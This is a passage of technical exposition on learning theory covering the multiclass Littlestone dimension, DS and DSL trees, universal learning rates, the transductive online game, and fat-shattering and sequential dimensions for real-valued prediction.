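In a Littlestone tree for many labels, each node has two edges, which can carry any two different labels. The depth of the deepest such tree is the multiclass Littlestone dimension, which we again call Ldim. Daniely and colleagues proved that it equals the optimal mistake bound for deterministic learners, even with infinitely many labels. The Standard Optimal Algorithm predicts the label whose remaining hypotheses have the largest Ldim, and as with two labels, every mistake lowers the Ldim of the hypotheses that remain. Daniely and colleagues also define a second tree dimension for learners that are told only whether their prediction was right.

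Converting a mistake bound into a guarantee for random examples takes on the order of (Ldim + log(1/δ))/ε examples. This conversion adds nothing for two labels, but with infinitely many it can be used to prove that a class is learnable when uniform convergence fails. For example, the Cantor class has infinite graph dimension, but its Ldim is 1 because the learner makes a mistake only the first time it sees a label other than a star. Doron-Arad and colleagues use this conversion to get their bound for text generators that show every intermediate token, so the bound holds even with infinitely many possible tokens.

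Until 2026 the conversion also gave the better bound whenever Ldim was well below DS^1.5. Pabbaraju's theorem now implies a bound of the same order as the conversion's, because DS ≤ Ldim. This inequality holds because fixing the label of one point in a pseudo-cube leaves a pseudo-cube on the other points, so a pseudo-cube on d points contains a Littlestone tree of depth d.

### Infinite trees with many labels

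For a fixed distribution and a countable set of labels, Hanneke and colleagues found in 2023 that the three rates of the binary theory carry over, up to logarithmic factors. The optimal rate is still e^(−n) if H has no infinite Littlestone tree. To separate the two slower cases, they replace VCL trees with DSL trees. Each node at level k of a DSL tree holds k points and a pseudo-cube of labelings of those points, and has one child for each labeling in the pseudo-cube. For each finite path, some hypothesis agrees with the labelings along it. If H has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite DSL tree, the optimal rate is 1/n. The 2023 upper bound had an extra factor of log² n, which Pabbaraju's theorem removes. If H has an infinite DSL tree, learning can be arbitrarily slow.

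With finitely many labels, it is enough to consider trees whose nodes meet the Natarajan condition. Hanneke and colleagues show that this is not enough with infinitely many labels, because some class has an infinite DSL tree but no tree with more than one level whose nodes all meet that condition.

The unlearnable class of Brukhim and colleagues has an exponential rate because, like the growing cubes, it has no infinite Littlestone tree. It has no such tree because only finitely many hypotheses remain once a label other than the special one appears.

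In May 2026 Hanneke and Wang studied the transductive game, in which the adversary reveals its infinite sequence of points in advance and the mistake bound may depend on that sequence. The number of mistakes can stay bounded, grow like log T, or grow in proportion to T, the number of rounds. The trees that separate these cases must be indifferent, meaning that all hypotheses from a node downward agree on the labels of the points at earlier nodes. The pruned trees behind the lower bound for the VCL dimension also have this property.

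This pruning always works with two labels but can fail with infinitely many. Take an infinite binary tree of points and one hypothesis for each finite path. Each hypothesis labels the points on its path with the path's directions and every other point with a label unique to that hypothesis. An adversary who chooses points as it goes can force a mistake in every round, but a learner who sees the list of points in advance can make at most two. The learner predicts that the path continues toward the next listed point that is not above the current one. If this prediction is wrong, that next point is off the path, and its label identifies the hypothesis.

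The number of mistakes stays bounded if H has no infinite indifferent Littlestone tree. To separate growth like log T from growth in proportion to T, Hanneke and Wang use trees with k points at each level-k node, as in a VCL tree, except that the two possible labels of each point may depend on the labels of the earlier points in the same node. If H has an infinite indifferent Littlestone tree but no infinite indifferent tree of this second kind, the number of mistakes grows like log T. If H has an infinite indifferent tree of the second kind, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to T.

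### Real-valued prediction

Suppose each hypothesis gives every point a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is the distance between the prediction and the label. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the size of the largest set of points that can be given fixed reference values so that, for every choice of above or below at each point, some function in H lies at least γ on the chosen side of each value. The sequential version replaces the set with a binary tree. Each node holds a point and a reference value, which may both depend on the earlier choices, and the dimension is the depth of the deepest tree in which every path is matched by some function in H in this way.

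| Class | Fat-shattering at scale γ | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Non-decreasing functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1] | ⌊1/(2γ)⌋ | ∞ for γ ≤ 1/2 |
| Linear functions with weights and inputs of length at most 1, in infinitely many dimensions | ⌊1/γ²⌋ | ⌊1/γ²⌋ |

If a non-decreasing function lies at least γ above the reference at one point and at least γ below it at the next larger point, the reference must rise by at least 2γ between them. At most 1/(2γ) such rises are possible. The sequential dimension is infinite because the class contains all thresholds, which allow a binary search.

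Suppose linear functions with weight vectors of length at most 1 shatter a tree of depth d at margin γ, and the inputs also have length at most 1. We choose a path through the tree by fair coin tosses, counting heads as +1 and tails as −1. The function for that path differs from the reference value by at least γ in the direction of the toss in every round, so the differences multiplied by their signs add up to at least dγ. The reference values contribute zero to this sum on average, because each is fixed before its toss. The rest of the sum is at most the length of the sum of the d inputs with random signs, which is at most √d on average. So dγ ≤ √d, which gives d ≤ 1/γ².

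On agnostic data, the two dimensions play the roles of VC and Ldim. Learning from random examples is possible exactly when the fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari proved that sublinear regret against an adversary is possible exactly when the sequential dimension is finite at every scale. To see why finiteness is necessary, suppose the adversary walks down a tree of depth d that H shatters at scale γ, choosing each label, 0 or 1, by a fair coin toss. Every prediction has an expected loss of 1/2, while some function in H does better by at least γ per round on average. The learner's expected regret over the d rounds is therefore at least γd.

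This adversary cannot work on realizable data, because the labels must be exact values of some function in H, and those values may identify the function. Suppose H has one function for each infinite string of bits. The function's value at point x is 3/4 times the x-th bit plus 1/8 times a number between 0 and 1 that encodes the entire string. Both dimensions are infinite at scale 1/4, with every reference value at 1/2. But a single exact value determines the string, so one example is enough to learn the function perfectly, and an online learner errs only in the first round. Finite dimensions are sufficient but not necessary for realizable learning, and the dimensions can overstate its difficulty by any amount.

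In 2023 Idan Attias, Steve Hanneke and colleagues gave a tight answer for the realizable online game, using trees with exact values on their edges. At each node, the adversary can force a loss of at least half the distance between the node's two values by revealing the one farther from the prediction. Add up these distances along each path of a tree, and take the smallest sum. The largest such sum over all trees equals the optimal total loss up to a constant factor. For the functions that encode their own strings, every such tree has depth one, so the total is less than 1. For random examples, the same group defined a scaled dimension based on the one-inclusion graph.
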